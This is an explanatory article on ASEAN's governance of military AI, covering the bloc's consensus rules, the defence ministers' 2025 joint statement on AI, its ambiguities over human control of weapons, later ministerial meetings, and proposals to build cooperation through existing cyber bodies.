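# Military AI governance in ASEAN: common ethical norms and human supervision of weapons

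## ASEAN's defence meetings and the basic terms of military AI

Military AI governance in ASEAN is the effort of Southeast Asian governments to agree on how their armed forces may use artificial intelligence (AI). The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), founded in 1967, has eleven members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and, since October 2025, Timor-Leste. Its defence ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in the defence sector in February 2025, and Abdul Rahman (2025), in *AI in Defence*, called on the region's militaries to consider what should follow it. ASEAN has no treaty or code of conduct on military AI. It does have a series of defence meetings with established ways of making decisions, and separate civilian AI guidance that does not cover the armed forces.

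### How ASEAN decides

The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007), a treaty that the ten members of the time signed in Singapore, sets out ASEAN's decision-making rules. Article 20 makes "consultation and consensus" the basic principle, and the Charter contains no voting procedure. Officials negotiate until no government objects to the text, so one government can hold up what ten others want. If consensus fails, the ASEAN Summit, the meeting of heads of state or government, may decide how to settle the matter, but the same basic principle applies to the leaders.

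Article 2 commits members to non-interference in one another's internal affairs, and a government that does not want its neighbours to examine its weapons programmes can appeal to that commitment. The article also binds members to uphold the international humanitarian law they have subscribed to, which governs armed conflict and includes duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm. A regional standard for military AI would therefore be based partly on law that members have already accepted, but it would be harder to settle who would check compliance.

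ASEAN has no enforcement body. The Summit decides on serious breaches of the Charter and on disputes that mediation, arbitration or another agreed procedure has failed to resolve. The Secretary-General, ASEAN's chief administrative officer, monitors whether states comply with the results of dispute settlement, but can only report to the Summit, where the government at fault also has a seat.

Under a formula known as "ASEAN Minus X", willing states can go ahead with a commitment while others wait, provided that all members agree to use the formula. The ASEAN Charter provides for this only in "the implementation of economic commitments" and has no equivalent for defence.

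### The defence ministers and the bodies around them

The ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) first met in Kuala Lumpur on 9 May 2006. It is ASEAN's highest mechanism for defence consultation and cooperation, according to the ADMM's *About the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting* (2026). Its stated purpose is to build trust through dialogue and openness. It is not an alliance and commands no forces. The country that chairs ASEAN also chairs the ADMM, and the Philippines holds both roles in 2026.

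A proposal reaches the ministers by a fixed route, which the ADMM's *2021 Concept Paper on the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting's External Engagements* (2021) lays out for requests from outside partners:

1. The partner takes its idea to the ASEAN member that acts as its "country coordinator", and the coordinator passes it to the ADMM's chair.
2. The chair puts it on the agenda of a working group of officials, which discusses it and makes a recommendation.
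3. The recommendation goes up to the ASEAN Defence Senior Officials' Meeting (ADSOM), usually a gathering of top civil servants from the defence ministries.
4. If ADSOM endorses the recommendation, the ministers take the decision.

Proposals from within ASEAN follow the same route, starting in the working group. VietNamNet reported that senior officials meeting in Malaysia in 2025 reviewed the working group's results and discussed new initiatives to put before the ministers. Under the concept paper, requests for engagement outside the usual channels need consensus "at a pace comfortable to all" members. Only member states and the ASEAN Secretariat may attend the plenary sessions of the working group and ADSOM. Outside specialists can speak at workshops, seminars and exercises, but not at the plenary sessions, where officials settle policy. This constrains discussion of AI, because much of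 the technical expertise is in companies and universities.

The ADMM-Plus brings in eight more countries: Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States. It first met in Hanoi in October 2010 and has met every year since 2017. ASEAN controls the agenda because its members discuss any new ADMM-Plus proposal among themselves before the eight partners consider it. Initiatives that begin in the ADMM also normally run among the ASEAN states before the ministers open them to others. A partner can still invite ASEAN militaries individually to its own activities, but these have no ASEAN endorsement.

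The practical work happens in Experts' Working Groups. The ADMM's *About the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting Plus* (2026) lists seven, on maritime security, counter-terrorism, disaster relief, peacekeeping, military medicine, mine clearance and cyber security. None deals specifically with AI. One ASEAN state and one partner co-chair each group for a three-year cycle, and the groups mostly produce exercises, training and manuals. India and Malaysia, for example, lead the counter-terrorism group in the current cycle, and ThePrint reported their plans for a table-top exercise in Malaysia in 2026 and a field exercise in India in 2027. The cyber security group's work is the closest to AI. Its members have compiled a directory of contacts, a glossary of cyber terms and a "Cyber Security Framework". The glossary matters because armed forces that use the same word for different systems will make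 little progress on a common rule.

The list of groups can change. In October 2025 the ministers adopted a protocol that, according to IN Diplomacy, updated the groups' structure. In June 2026 officials from ASEAN and the partner countries reviewed who would co-chair the 2027–2030 cycle, as Radyo Pilipinas reported in *ADSOM-Plus Working Group Reviews Progress on Defense Initiatives* (2026). The start of a new cycle is the obvious time to add a new subject.

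Ministers also receive advice from the Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions (NADI). "Track II" means unofficial talks, where participants can explore ideas without committing their governments. NADI's members are defence think tanks, many of them military. Malaysia's Ministry of Defence described the network as a complement to the ADMM's formal process in *Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025), and a serving lieutenant general chaired that year's annual meeting. A concept paper of October 2017 strengthened the link between the two bodies so that the ministers could consider NADI's recommendations, according to a NADI document published by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The ministers do not have to accept these recommendations. NADI's *Chairman's Report* (2025) records the discussion at an August 2025 meeting in Thailand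 devoted to AI in defence.

### Civilian AI policy and the ASEAN Guide

ASEAN divides its work into political-security, economic and socio-cultural "communities", or pillars. The January 2026 reprint of the Charter places the defence ministers in the political-security pillar and the digital ministers in the economic one. Each group reports to its own pillar's council. Their work comes together only at a higher level, among the foreign ministers and at the Summit, although the leaders can instruct ministers to meet jointly on a matter that involves more than one pillar.

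ASEAN developed its AI policy on the economic side of its work. Its digital ministers endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* at a meeting that ended on 2 February 2024 (Fong, 2025). The Guide recommended an ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance to oversee the region's initiatives (ASEAN, 2024), and the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World reported that the ministers agreed to set up a specialised group. ASEAN (2025) followed with an expanded guide on generative AI, which produces text or images. These documents are mainly for organisations that build or use AI. *From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024) called the original Guide a practical aid for such organisations "as opposed to a policy playbook for governments".

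The Guide has seven principles:

- Transparency and explainability: people should know when an organisation is using AI, and be able to understand the reasons for its output.
- Fairness and equity: organisations should test for bias and correct it.
- Security and safety: systems should withstand attack, and humans should be able to intervene to prevent harm.
- Human-centricity: AI should benefit people and should not manipulate them.
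- Privacy and data governance: organisations should protect personal data and control who has access to it.
- Accountability and integrity: those who deploy a system answer for its decisions.
- Robustness and reliability: a system should perform consistently, including with unexpected inputs.

Several of these would make sense in a defence ministry, but it is unclear whether the Guide was meant to apply to one. Its stated scope is AI "in commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". Dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes. Read literally, the phrase includes dual-use systems, but "non-" could also apply to both adjectives, which would exclude them. The Guide's list of definitions does not include "dual-use", and The ASEAN Magazine's *The ASEAN Economic Community Digest* repeats the wording without explaining it.

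Purely military systems fall outside the Guide on either reading. The literal reading seems better, but it adds little to what the Guide covers. A company that sells image-recognition software to both a port authority and a navy could use the Guide while developing the product, but a naval officer deciding whether to fire on what the software has identified would find nothing in it about the use of force. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the National University of Singapore similarly writes in the Centre on Asia and Globalisation's *ASEAN Bulletin Issue 5* (2025) that the Guide "does not directly address" AI in the defence sector and that ASEAN needs clear guidelines.

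The Guide is also voluntary, as is most civilian AI policy in the region. The exception is Vietnam, which passed an AI law in December 2025 that takes effect in stages from March 2026, as Kristina Fong explained in Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*.

### What the military terms mean

Military AI is any use of AI by armed forces. Most uses, such as software that predicts when a helicopter will need a new gearbox, have little to do with firing weapons. The term also covers surveillance and target selection, and this range makes it hard to write one rule for all military AI.

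A decision-support system recommends targets or actions, but a person decides. A program might sort through drone footage, mark the vehicles that look like rocket launchers and give an artillery officer a ranked list. According to Gomez, Singapore unveiled a system of this general type during its Forging Sabre exercise in 2024.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage a target without further human intervention. For example, a drone could circle over a coast, detect a radar signal that matches its stored data and dive on the source. Governments still dispute the exact definition. Gomez wrote that the Philippines and Indonesia had signalled interest in acquiring such weapons.

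Two further terms describe the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement, as when a drone proposes a target but cannot attack until an operator confirms it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it, as when a ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles while an officer watches, ready to switch it off. A weapon supervised in this second way can therefore still be an autonomous weapon under the definition above.

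The civilian Guide uses similar terms, with examples from medicine and driving. Its "human-over-the-loop" corresponds roughly to on the loop, and it adds "human-out-of-the-loop" for systems that nobody can override. The Guide generally advises keeping a human in the loop where harm would be both severe and likely, which would seem to cover weapons. It also lets organisations consider whether human involvement is "operationally feasible", and gives high-speed financial trading as a case where approving each decision is not. Missile defence has the same problem of speed. Anyone applying the Guide's method to weapons would have to decide whether the risk of harm or feasibility takes priority, and the Guide does not explain how to do so for the use of force.

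The Guide also warns of "rubber stamping risk", in which a person grows so used to a system being right that they approve its occasional error out of habit. Gomez raises the same concern about soldiers who have grown accustomed to AI in civilian life. A decision-support system formally leaves the decision with a human, but the value of this arrangement depends on the human's time, information and training.

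### Principle, code and treaty

The proposals for ASEAN differ in legal form as well as content. One example is the idea that a person must remain responsible for every attack.

A principle is a standard that governments declare they will follow. Each government decides what the principle means for its own forces, and a government that ignores it may lose credibility but breaks no law.

A code of conduct turns the idea into specific behaviour. It might call for a named officer to approve each strike, the armed forces to record the approval, and ministries to tell one another which systems they have tested. A code can be voluntary or binding, depending on its text, but even a voluntary one is usually precise enough for others to notice when a state departs from it. The ADMM has already written down expected conduct in its guidelines for encounters between military aircraft and for interaction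 at sea.

A treaty creates legal duties for the states that join it. For example, all ten members had to ratify the ASEAN Charter under their own national procedures before it could enter into force, and each must take "all necessary measures", including domestic legislation, to carry it out. A treaty on autonomous weapons could require a state to give up certain weapons altogether. It would not be enforced automatically, but its drafters could include a procedure for disputes, which would then apply under the Charter.

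Opinions differ on what ASEAN should do next. Some argue that governments should keep to voluntary principles and apply them through the ADMM and the other forums they already attend. Others want the defence ministers to negotiate a regional code on how armed forces test, use and supervise military AI. A third group argues that autonomous weapons need legal prohibitions and restrictions, because a state can set a voluntary promise aside when it matters most.

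## What the defence ministers agreed in 2025 and what followed

ASEAN's defence ministers adopted their first joint statement on AI at a retreat in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025. The statement (ASEAN, 2025) is three pages long, with thirteen numbered paragraphs of preamble and four commitments. As its title suggests, it is mostly about cooperation. One commitment concerns responsibility for the use of AI, and the other three concern sharing knowledge and building up the armed forces' abilities.

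### The preamble

The preamble of a diplomatic text records what the parties noticed, welcomed or worried about, and their commitments come after it. In the 2025 Joint Statement, every preamble paragraph after the first opens with a word such as "recognising" or "noting", and none contains a commitment.

The early paragraphs group AI with "non-traditional security challenges", a term for threats other than war between states, such as disasters, terrorism and cyber attacks. They also refer to ASEAN's plans for dealing with the misuse of AI and communications technology. This starting point suits governments that would rather not discuss one another's weapons programmes.

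The ministers then welcomed the ASEAN Guide, the civilian working group on AI governance and a "Responsible AI Roadmap". They did not extend the Guide to their own forces. A defence ministry may borrow from it, but the statement contains no instruction to do so. The statement's next paragraph notes United Nations work on the subject, including a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain.

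Paragraph 7 lists greater precision and accuracy as benefits, and an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and "lowering the threshold for conflict" as risks. The threshold could fall if a government became more willing to use force because it was risking machines instead of soldiers. The ministers did not explain what they meant by overdependence, but it is close to the rubber-stamping problem that the civilian Guide describes. Two further paragraphs mention AI's "substantial potential" and its role as a "catalyst" for innovation in defence, so the tone is favourable on the whole.

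In paragraph 11, the ministers note that the defence establishments of member states are already incorporating AI in military applications, but they do not name the countries or the systems. Even so, a government would find it hard to argue later that the ministers were talking about a distant future.

Only paragraph 10 refers to human control. In it, the ministers recognised a need for "appropriate safeguards", some of which would "relate to human judgement and control" when armed forces use force. The safeguards are meant to ensure that armed forces apply AI responsibly and consistently with "their respective obligations" under international law.

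The wording gives each government considerable discretion, including over which safeguards are appropriate. A measure that "relates to" human control could be a rule that an officer approves every strike, or just a training course for operators. The word "respective" allows for states having joined different treaties. The ministers recognised a need to act but did not commit to any specific action.

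### Responsibility and human control

In the first commitment, the ministers agreed to promote the "accountable and responsible use of AI in the defence sector", "ensuring that accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines". The commitment links this to international law, including international humanitarian law, and to unnamed ASEAN instruments and ethical guidelines.

The agreed wording is ambiguous because "ensuring" does not match "promote" grammatically. The ministers may have agreed to ensure that people remain responsible, or only to promote arrangements that keep them responsible. The mismatch may be just a drafting error, but a government under pressure could rely on the weaker reading.

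Responsibility and control are different. Suppose a member state's navy launches a drone that searches an area of sea and attacks any vessel matching a stored profile. The drone sinks a fishing boat without anyone approving that attack, and a neighbouring government complains that the navy ignored the 2025 Joint Statement.

If the neighbour cites paragraph 10, the accused government can easily reply that it recognised the need for safeguards and adopted some. It trained the crew, limited the search area and set the drone to shut down after an hour. The paragraph sets no standard that the neighbour could use to show that these safeguards are inadequate.

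If the neighbour cites the first commitment, the government can name the officer who ordered the launch and say that officer is responsible for the result. On that view, the navy has kept the commitment, although no person chose the boat as a target. The commitment determines who is responsible after an attack but doesn't specify how much a person must know or decide beforehand.

Conversely, a ministry could keep a human in the loop and still break the first commitment by leaving nobody answerable. For example, an officer might approve every strike on a computer's recommendation, and the ministry might then blame the software for an unlawful one and close the case.

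The neighbour could make a better argument by reading the two passages together. Paragraph 10 presents safeguards on human judgement and control as a way to ensure the "responsible application" of AI, and the first commitment is to promote "responsible use". On this reading, a navy without such safeguards is not using AI responsibly. This is a fair interpretation, since a preamble normally helps readers understand the commitments below it. But the preamble covers only measures that "relate to" human control, so the accused government could still cite its training course as such a measure.

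If the statement had included a commitment to keep human judgement and control over the use of force, the accused government would have had to explain who decided to attack the boat and what that person knew at the time, not just name someone to take the blame. The statement would still not have been legally binding, because the text ASEAN published has no provision for ratification or settling disputes.

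In the fishing boat case, the neighbour's strongest complaint would therefore rest on international humanitarian law, which already obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants. The ministers created no new duty by referring to that law, but they made it awkward for any of them to argue that AI is too new for existing law to cover.

### Cooperation, cyber bodies and working groups

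The second commitment is to promote cooperation that enhances the "technological capabilities" of ASEAN's defence establishments and "progressively" reduces the disparities among them. The ministers plan to do this through exchanges of best practices and lessons learned, knowledge-sharing, technology transfer, technical assistance, training and joint research. They set no budget or target and named no country as a donor. Technology transfer will be "on mutually agreed terms", so a state can decline to share the systems it owns.

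This commitment would help the poorer forces acquire and use AI. Whether it would also help them use it safely depends on what they choose to teach and study. A joint research project could examine how often target-recognition software mistakes a trawler for a patrol boat, or try to make it faster, and both would fit the wording. The list does not mention testing or legal advice.

The third commitment is to develop cooperation that strengthens "our collective AI knowledge and capacity". It lists three existing bodies that could carry this out: the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network, the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence, and the ADMM-Plus Experts' Working Group on Cyber Security. The first two are part of ASEAN's own defence cooperation.

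There is a practical case for this choice because military AI is software that depends on data and networks. An attacker who corrupts the data can make a sound system misidentify its targets. Cyber specialists know about such attacks and already meet one another, but they do not usually decide when a frigate may fire. A discussion of human control would also need commanders, military lawyers and the officers who write rules of engagement, and the commitment does not provide for including them. Its stated aim is to build knowledge and capacity, and it does not authorise the three bodies to draft rules.

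In the fourth commitment, the ministers agreed to encourage the ADMM-Plus working groups to include AI in their work "where appropriate". For example, the mine-clearance group could compare software that finds mines in drone images, and the disaster-relief group could compare software that maps flood damage. Questions about the use of force are more likely to come up in the groups on maritime security, counter-terrorism and peacekeeping. The ministers asked all the groups to consider AI's risks as well as its advantages, but each group decides what is appropriate.

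ASEAN's ministers also cannot simply instruct these groups, which officials from partner countries co-chair. A joint statement adopted later in the year by the ADMM-Plus (2025) describes contributions to the groups as "flexible, voluntary, nonbinding and resource-efficient". A group could leave AI off its programme for a whole three-year cycle without breaking any rule.

### What the statement leaves out

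The 2025 Joint Statement lacks several things that a reader might expect in an agreement on military AI:

- **Definitions.** The ministers did not define AI, the defence sector or the use of force. A government could decide that an older automatic missile-defence gun does not count as AI and so falls outside the statement.
- **Autonomous weapons.** Neither this term nor the word "weapon" appears. The ministers took no position on whether a machine may select and attack a target by itself, and they did not mention decision-support systems either.
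- **Prohibitions.** The text rules out no use of AI. The word "never" occurs once, in the clause on responsibility.
- **Reporting.** Members do not have to tell one another which systems they have fielded or what safeguards they apply. They agreed to exchange best practices, and each government chooses which of its practices to show.
- **A review date.** There is no timetable for any of the four commitments, and no meeting at which the ministers must return to them.
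- **A dedicated body.** The cyber bodies and working groups receive AI as an extra subject. No official or committee has the task of following up the statement as a whole.

Some of this is normal for a first text that ten governments had to accept by consensus. Agreeing on a definition of AI alone could have taken officials months, and each additional obligation would have given any government another chance to object.

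The ministers have nevertheless produced more specific documents on other subjects. In October 2025 they adopted guidelines for the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network and a roadmap with "key activities and milestones", according to the Kuala Lumpur Joint Declaration (ASEAN, 2025). They also adopted guiding principles for defence cooperation on underwater infrastructure, such as seabed cables, and a standard operating procedure for cooperation among armed forces in a pandemic. The cyber network existed before it had a roadmap, and the ministers could also add one to their cooperation on AI. Consensus alone therefore does not explain why the AI statement is so general.

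### How summaries have changed the meaning

Summaries may make the statement seem stronger than it is. The entry *Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted joint statement on cooperation* in Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy changes worldwide, credits the ministers with a commitment to responsible AI use "while ensuring human control over the use of force".

The Digital Policy Alert entry combines wording from two parts of the ministers' statement. "Ensuring" comes from the first commitment, where it applies to responsibility. "Control over the use of force" comes from paragraph 10 of the preamble, where it follows "measures that relate to". Together, the phrases suggest that the ministers promised to ensure this control, when they only acknowledged a need for measures related to it. Digital Policy Alert also files the statement under "Design and testing standards",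 although the ministers set no standards for either.

In their statement, the ministers recognised a need for safeguards relating to human control, and committed themselves to promoting responsible use and to keeping responsibility with people. They did not use the phrase "human in the loop" or describe a step at which a person must approve an attack. Nothing in the statement expressly forbids a member state from deploying a weapon with a human on the loop, or one with no means of intervention after launch.

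The ministers' own later summary of the AI statement leaves out responsibility and human control. Eight months after the statement, ASEAN's Kuala Lumpur Joint Declaration described it as one that "promotes collaboration to enhance collective defence capabilities in AI" and shows the ADMM's role in dealing with non-traditional security challenges. One sentence in a long declaration does not amend the statement, and the statement's first commitment still stands. But the sentence suggests that the ministers, or the officials who drafted it for them, were thinking mainly of capability, which is also the subject of three of the statement's four commitments.

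### The Kuala Lumpur meetings of October and November 2025

On the eve of the next full round of meetings, the 19th ADMM in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, told reporters that the meetings would "also adopt" a joint statement on AI in defence, which would balance innovation with accountability. The Star reported his remarks under the headline *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement*. Such coverage can give the impression that the ministers agreed a second text on AI.

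There was no second statement. The decisive evidence is the Kuala Lumpur Joint Declaration of 31 October, which dates the AI statement to the February retreat. The title Khaled gave is also nearly identical to that of the Penang document. The declaration "welcomes" the AI statement but "adopts" various other papers. This difference proves little, because ASEAN also used "welcome" for a text that the ministers had adopted that same day.

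MINDEF's *ASEAN Defence Ministers Reaffirm Commitment to Regional Peace and Adopt New Cooperation* (2025), a news release from Singapore's defence ministry, describes the main documents from the meeting and also includes none on AI. Khaled may have been counting everything the ministers adopted during Malaysia's year as chair. According to The Star, he also called the 25 initiatives "a record for a single year", and a yearly total could include the February statement.

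Timor-Leste, which was not yet an ASEAN member in February, joined the Kuala Lumpur declaration and thereby welcomed the AI statement, though in rather general terms.

Several of the other papers the ministers adopted could support work on AI, most obviously the cyber roadmap, but also the plan for collaboration among defence industries and the rules for a network of military colleges. The declaration does not connect any of these with AI. It praises NADI's annual meeting for that year but does not mention the August meeting at which NADI's institutes discussed AI in defence.

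On the same day, ASEAN (2025) issued a separate statement on the defence sector's part in the bloc's plans up to 2045. The ministers referred to "leveraging technology" and to exploring new forms of collaboration in areas of "niche expertise". Either phrase would cover military AI, but the statement does not mention it.

On 1 November the ministers met their eight partners. This was their first chance after Penang to raise the fourth commitment, on the working groups, with the governments that help run those groups. The meeting's joint statement commends all seven groups and refers to "emerging, increasingly complex" security challenges, but does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The ADMM-Plus members may have discussed the subject, but they did not repeat ASEAN's request to the working groups in their joint statement.

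### The Philippine chair and the Cebu meetings

AI seemed likely to return to the agenda under the Philippines, which took over as chair for 2026. Bernama's *Philippines to Push For Practical Defence Cooperation For ASEAN* (2025) covered the launch of the programme in Makati City on 4 December, where an official read out a speech by Gilberto Teodoro, the defence secretary. Teodoro promised to build on ASEAN's progress in key areas, including AI, maritime security, disaster resilience and peacekeeping. The report mentions no planned document on AI or meeting devoted to it.

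The reports from the first half of 2026 concern subjects other than AI. *ASEAN Defence Ministers Push For Greater Military Cooperation At Shangri-La Dialogue* (Abu Hassan, 2026) reports that the ministers met informally in Singapore on 30 May and agreed to hold more joint training and exercises, especially for disaster relief. A month later, a working group of senior officials met by video to review the drafts for the autumn meetings. *Philippines Finalises Asean 2026 Defence Initiatives* (Bernama, 2026) mentions a joint declaration, a joint statement and the work of ASEAN's peacekeeping centres, but not AI. Judging by the ADMM's usual procedure, a new text on AI would have needed to be well advanced by then to reach the ministers in October.

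The 20th ADMM took place in Cebu on 28 October 2026. The Vietnamese government's online newspaper emphasised solidarity and closer defence cooperation in its headline (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, *Hội nghị Bộ trưởng Quốc phòng ADMM-20*, 2026). Teodoro, who presided, opened with three priorities: ASEAN unity, practical cooperation and candid discussion of threats to the region. *Stronger regional unity essential* (Angeles, 2026) reports that he applied these to the South China Sea and the ceasefire between Cambodia and Thailand.

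The ministers adopted two main documents. One marks the fiftieth anniversary of the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, in which Southeast Asian states renounced the threat or use of force against one another. The other, the Manila Joint Declaration, *Navigating Our Future Together*, marks the ADMM's twentieth anniversary. According to *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* (Angeles, 2026), the documents reaffirm shared principles, regional cooperation and "ASEAN centrality", the idea that ASEAN should lead the region's security institutions.

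That account does not mention AI, but it is a brief news summary, and the anniversary declaration may still address the subject. A reporter could easily have missed a line welcoming the 2025 Joint Statement, like the one in Kuala Lumpur. The ministers also adopted five new cooperation initiatives, which Angeles did not describe. The coverage therefore offers no evidence of a new agreement on military AI at Cebu, but it does not rule one out.

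The ADMM-Plus met the following day, with China represented by its defence attaché in Manila. Teodoro again listed three priorities. He asked the governments to base their cooperation on international law and to continue the work of the ADMM-Plus, including on maritime security, disaster resilience, underwater infrastructure and exchanges among young officials. He also wanted more cooperation on food and energy security, and protection for migrant workers and seafarers caught up in wars. The Philippine list from the previous December had included maritime security, disaster resilience and AI, but AI does not appear in the remarks that Angeles reported.

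Other crises that year may explain the change of emphasis. The ministers were watching over a fragile ceasefire between two members, and wars elsewhere were disrupting food and fuel supplies. Officials may also have continued to work on AI in the cyber bodies, where the 2025 Joint Statement had placed it, without bringing the results to the ministers.

### Singapore's turn as chair

Singapore took over as chair of the ASEAN defence meetings on 29 October 2026, as the ADMM-Plus closed, and succeeds the Philippines as chair of ASEAN itself in 2027. AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026) quotes Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, as saying the ADMM and ADMM-Plus need to remain relevant to "current and emerging challenges". He also spoke of countries' "diversity of capabilities" and called for "an overlapping network of bilateral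 and plurilateral ties" (plurilateral ties involve several states, but not necessarily all). Chan was talking about defence cooperation in general, and AsiaOne reported no plan for AI.

His remark would partly suit AI cooperation, since a few states with the necessary expertise could start a project and others could join later. It fits less well with a common rule on human supervision, because every member would have to agree to it.

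Because the ADMM-Plus working groups change cycles during its year as chair, Singapore could propose a group on military AI, or ask each existing group to include the subject in its 2027–2030 programme. Singapore and Brunei also sponsored the October 2025 protocol that guides what MINDEF calls the "refresh" of the groups. A new group would need the consent of the other ten members and a partner country willing to co-chair it.

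## The case for voluntary principles and existing bodies

Supporters of voluntary principles expect armed forces to keep adopting AI whatever ASEAN decides. Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman, a research fellow at RSIS in Singapore, calls this "an unstoppable trend" and compares it to the arrival of aircraft in the early 1900s, which changed warfare but also gave armed forces a way to bring help after disasters. He wants ASEAN to monitor the risks of military AI while its militaries look for peaceful uses they can share. Participants in NADI's August 2025 meeting also agreed that halting AI was "not an option", according to the *Chairman's Report* (2025).

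The prediction is plausible, but it doesn't settle what ASEAN should do. Miguel Alberto Gomez, who called for clear ASEAN guidelines in the Centre on Asia and Globalisation's bulletin, also expects governments to keep building up their military AI. If adoption is certain, ASEAN could have a reason to write rules early. The case for waiting depends more on how governments build trust in one another and whether a new body would achieve anything.

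### Trust before rules

Abdul Rahman said in Free Malaysia Today's *Asean urged to address AI threats amid South China Sea tensions* (2025) that rules work better when the parties to a dispute already trust one another. He doubted whether ASEAN governments would accept restrictions on their options in the South China Sea. Indonesia, for example, is developing drones with Turkey that could help it defend the waters around its Natuna islands. A government that expects to need such drones against a stronger rival has good reason to refuse limits on them, or to accept only vague ones. It risks much less by joining a flood-mapping exercise, and its officers would still learn what their neighbours' systems do and whom to call when something goes wrong.

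Nguyen Khanh and Huy San make a similar argument in *On ASEAN cooperation in the field of Artificial Intelligence in defence sector* (2025), published in a Vietnamese defence journal. They write that joint programmes can demonstrate transparency and human oversight, "thereby shaping rules and norms".

Practical work may also produce better rules. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) concluded that general principles become testable only in specific contexts, and its *AISE Markers Series* (2026) describes a gap between such principles and the decisions operators face. For instance, "keep meaningful human oversight" is easy to endorse, but an officer with forty drone images and ten minutes needs to know which ones to check. Ministries that have watched officers attempt this could write more specific rules.

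The argument is also political. Abdul Rahman (2025), in *Harnessing Emerging Technologies in Defence*, wrote that ASEAN must be useful to stay relevant, and that its relevance gives members a practical reason to remain united while the major powers compete for influence. On this reasoning, a long dispute over a weapons text could harm ASEAN more than the text would help it.

Negotiating a new text could take a long time. Brigadier General Win Bo of Myanmar's armed forces warned the NADI meeting that non-interference and consensus preserve trust but can slow the adoption of "robust AI-based security strategies". He favoured a shared framework for responsible use, but the risk of delay also gives governments a reason to prefer activities that can start without a newly negotiated text. Abdul Rahman told Free Malaysia Today that a one-year chairmanship was too short for much progress on AI in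 defence. A permanent centre with its own staff can continue a project when the chair changes.

Abdul Rahman is open to common standards. His proposals leave room for new initiatives, and one result he hopes for is a regional consensus on the minimum level of human oversight. He disagrees with those who want a code now largely about what should come first.

### The RSIS proposals

Abdul Rahman first proposes that the ADMM's existing platforms monitor the risks of AI. He worries about loss of human control leading governments to misread one another, safeguards falling behind the technology, and cyber attacks on the data and networks AI needs. He cites the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI) spread during the fighting and both sides used drones in ways he thinks could make frequent small strikes seem normal.

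He gives much of the work to the "points of contact", the officials who represent their countries on these platforms. They would pass discussions and analysis to the relevant departments of their defence ministries. Without this step, a report on drones and escalation might never reach the officers who plan drone patrols.

He also wants defence officials to talk to their civilian counterparts. They could discuss the risks and responsible use of AI with the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance. The ASEAN Regional Computer Emergency Response Team, a civilian body that helps national teams share information about cyber attacks, could advise them on attacks against AI systems and by attackers who use AI. A navy may depend on a civilian port's power supply or telephone network, so it has an interest in the security of both.

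These links were still missing a year later. Abdul Rahman (2026), in *Securing ASEAN Cyberspace*, described the regional emergency team as "strictly civilian" and the defence ministers' information-sharing tools as "strictly military". He argued that civilian and military specialists tend to work in parallel because of a lack of trust and different vocabulary. Under his revised proposal, the ASEAN Cybersecurity Coordinating Committee would explore cooperation between the regional team and the armed forces' incident-response teams.

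That committee is an awkward place to start. ASEAN's cybersecurity strategy for 2026–2030 describes it as consisting of one working group on cyber crime and another on information and media (ASEAN, 2026). It reports to the digital ministers, and the description includes no defence body. Governments using existing institutions would therefore still need to change who attends, or at least arrange joint meetings.

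The last part of the RSIS plan is to use AI outside combat. Militaries could use commercially available drones to search for survivors and deliver supplies. They could also use generative AI to write more difficult scenarios for table-top exercises, in which officers talk through a crisis without deploying forces. In Abdul Rahman's most detailed example, a maritime security exercise, software would try to predict intent from ships' behaviour, and sea drones would help patrol large areas. Participants would examine the risks of these tools as well as the benefits.

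In *When Regulating AI, ASEAN Should Remain Committed to Responsible Behaviour*, Gatra Priyandita of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute suggests a related kind of exchange, in which governments share their best oversight practices and so become more open about how their security forces use AI. But Priyandita also wants specific guidelines on human agency in decisions to use force, which goes further than sharing experience.

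### The Cyber Defence Network and the Centre of Excellence

Adam Leong Kok Wey, who represented the National Defence University of Malaysia at the NADI meeting, proposed adding AI security to the agenda of the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network instead of creating a new platform. According to NADI, he wanted to avoid duplicated effort and give AI-security activities a "centralized command hub". The network would handle training, joint exercises, shared resources and defensive measures.

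The proposal is more ambitious than the argument about duplication suggests. The university also wants the network to coordinate offensive operations and establish regional AI ethics and regulations, partly because it fears AI may one day escape human control. Governments would save the cost of a new organisation, but they would still have to agree on the regulations. Coordinating offensive operations would be harder still, since some members have disputes with one another.

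The Malaysian-led Cyber Defence Network connects the cyber defence agencies of ASEAN's armed forces. The National Interest's *The State of Cyber Defense Cooperation in ASEAN* calls for members to strengthen the network and keep integrating these agencies, because sharing intelligence would help countries with fewer resources. The network's tasks overlap with those of the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence (ACICE). According to ACICE's *Our Activities*, the Centre hosts some of the network's meetings and distributes its own cyber security reports through the network.

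The defence ministers established the Centre in June 2021, and it opened at Singapore's Changi naval base in July 2023. MINDEF's *ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence* (2023) describes separate sections for cyber security, information threats and research. The Centre sends monthly reports and runs a platform where members post details of malicious software, so that one country's discovery can protect the others. Members' militaries also exchange unclassified warnings on a Telegram channel. An advisory board with representatives from every member state suggests research topics and joint work with other ADMM initiatives. The board could add AI to the Centre's programme without a new treaty or institution.

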